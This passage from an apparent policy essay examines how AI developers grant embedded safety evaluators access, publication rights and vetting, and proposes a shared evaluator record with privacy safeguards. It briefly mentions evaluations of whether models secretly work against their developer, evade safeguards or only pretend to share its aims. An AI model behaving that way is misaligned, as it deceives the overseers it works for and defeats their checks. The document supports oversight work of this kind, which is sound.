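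METR is in Anthropic's top tier, so it can publish on risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. In return, the six team members are bound by agreements and work separately from the rest of METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees.

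The day before, according to Reuters, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about limits on access and redactions. Anthropic's terms clearly cover redactions, but its promise that staff can share information doesn't necessarily mean they can do so without their managers knowing. Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the other on automated AI research.

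### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's equivalent is newer and narrower. Its November agreements each cover a different subject:

- Apollo is to assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.
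- Transluce is to spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a longer follow-up in early 2027.
- Goodfire is to analyse what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has published the most detail, so its terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

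| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the developer withholds | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Anything it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
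| Talking to staff | Staff may treat the team as colleagues | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the announcement quoted by thezvi. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that his team gave a contractor access to an unreleased model before her checks were finished. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the login records to report this, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence of its own failures.

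OpenAI defends the limits as a starting point. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

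### Whether vetting is in scope, and who vets the evaluators

None of the announced engagements clearly includes an audit of how the developer vets its own staff. METR's right to publish about Anthropic's "practices" is broad enough to cover vetting, but nothing suggests that METR has asked for personnel files, and employees might reasonably object if it did. OpenAI's four assessments cover models, monitoring and tests. thezvi complains that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which would include vetting. The White House Accord may provide a basis for such an audit, because it calls for outside checks on internal controls, and staff vetting is an internal control.

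A SOC 2 report is an outside accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, which can include background checks on new staff. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months, which the auditor usually tests by sampling files. METR has a Type I certification, so an outsider has examined the design of its controls but may not have tested whether staff followed them. In its *Security Measures*, OpenAI commits to yearly outside audits, including Type II. But these commitments concern its commercial services, so the sampled files may not include those of researchers who work only on unreleased models.

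METR vets the people it hires, and the developer decides whether METR is good enough. Anthropic requires evaluators of its most advanced models to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when an evaluation has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Independence includes having no stake in Anthropic. According to Clubic, newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

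Giving evaluators limited access at first is a sensible way to build a track record. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got the highest level of access, so Anthropic had seen its work and knew it could keep a secret. But only Anthropic has seen all of that evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether a partner that stays at the lowest level is careless with secrets or just more critical than Anthropic would like. Critics of METR, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it isn't truly independent because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has ties.

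Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer.) A developer has good reason to screen people who will see unreleased models, and OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* already require subcontractors on its services work to verify their staff's identity and screen their backgrounds before assigning them. But a developer could also use its power to approve individuals to keep out known critics. OpenAI could reduce suspicion of this by limiting refusals to stated security grounds, giving the assessor written reasons and publishing the number of refusals. An outside auditor could then read the refusals along with the other files.

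The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, may not require background checks on embedded evaluators. Whether the Code requires a check depends on access to a model's weights. METR's six evaluators probably can't read the weights directly, because the weights would reveal much of the architecture, which Anthropic withholds.

### Three ways to share results between developers

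METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models for both. The same small group of people will therefore face the same checks repeatedly unless developers share results. There are three ways to organise the sharing.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer repeats every check | A mistake affects one developer | Slow and expensive; a liar caught by one may still get past another |
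| Developers accept each other's checks | Fast | The first developer's mistake spreads to all of them |
| Developers read a common record | Each sees the evidence and can decide for itself | Errors and accusations follow people everywhere |

Repeating checks for each developer wastes a lot of effort. If 40 evaluators each work for five developers and a full check takes ten hours, repeating it takes 2,000 hours, while checking each person once takes 400. Some evaluations last only four days, so the delay may matter more than the hours spent.

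But sharing a result also means that one mistake can affect every developer that relies on it. Suppose a check has a 10 percent chance of missing a false doctorate. If one developer does the check and four copy the result, all five have a 10 percent chance of being fooled together. If each does its own check and their errors are unrelated, each still has a 10 percent chance of being fooled, but the chance that all five are fooled is 1 in 100,000. Honest people face a similar trade-off. If each check wrongly flags 2 percent of them, someone who goes through five separate checks has nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong flag, but she can probably still work for the other four developers. With a single shared check, the chance is only 2 percent, but a wrong flag could shut her out of the whole field.

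The US government requires its agencies, with some exceptions, to accept each other's background investigations and clearances. This saves time, but it also left agencies across the government relying on files that USIS had allegedly never finished. American health insurers more often use a common record. A doctor enters her details once in a database run by the nonprofit CAQH and chooses which insurers may read them. The insurers still have to confirm important claims at the source.

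For AI evaluators, the best arrangement is probably a common record of facts, with each developer making its own judgement.

| Information | How to handle it |
|---|---|
| Identity | Share, but compare the person's face with the record again on arrival |
| Degrees and dates of employment | Share, with the name of the source and the date of the check |
| Seeded test results | Share with consent, including how others did on the same test |
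| Criminal and financial records | Don't share; they go out of date, and the law often limits who may see them |
| Conflicts of interest | Ask again, because the answers differ for each developer |
| Disputed accusations and opinions about someone's character | Don't share; ask the former employer directly |

The record should never contain a general verdict such as "suitable". Someone suited to attacking public models may not be suited to working with the weights, and busy developers would be tempted to skip the evidence behind the verdict. The record should also carry expiry dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Similarly, a check on someone's current employer should lapse when that person changes jobs.

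### Privacy, corrections and blacklists

In the US, an organisation that regularly collects information about people and supplies it to employers generally counts as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, even if it is a nonprofit cooperative. The operator of a shared record would therefore probably have to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, show people their files and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. European data protection law gives people similar rights to see and correct their data, and requires organisations to have a lawful reason for holding each item.

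Developers may keep acting on an error in the central record after it has been corrected. Suppose a registrar wrongly reports that an evaluator never received her doctorate, and three developers read the entry before she gets it fixed. The record's operator should log who read each entry, send them the correction and ask them to reconsider any decision that depended on the error. The evaluator should be able to see the log too, because she may not otherwise know why she stopped getting work.

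The worst outcome would be a secret blacklist like the one in the British construction industry. In 2009 the UK's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, a body funded by more than 40 construction firms, and found files on 3,213 people. Firms paid to check applicants' names against the files. Many files recorded union activity, and some workers appeared in them after complaining about safety on building sites. People couldn't correct entries they didn't know existed. In 2016 several of the largest firms apologised and paid compensation to hundreds of workers.

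Safety evaluators could suffer the same treatment for unwelcome findings. An entry such as "difficult over confidentiality" might describe someone who leaked secrets or someone who objected to a redaction. If OpenAI could add its account of the three researchers it dismissed to a record that every developer reads, an unresolved dispute might end their careers in the field. Competing developers that agreed not to work with someone could also be breaking antitrust law.

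If the shared record leaves out accusations, a dishonest evaluator could move from one developer to the next before any of them shared their suspicions. Asking former clients directly would catch some of these people. For the rest, the record could include misconduct findings made by a court, regulator or independent panel after the person had seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. A developer with a serious complaint would then have to prove it to one of these bodies before its competitors could read it in the record.
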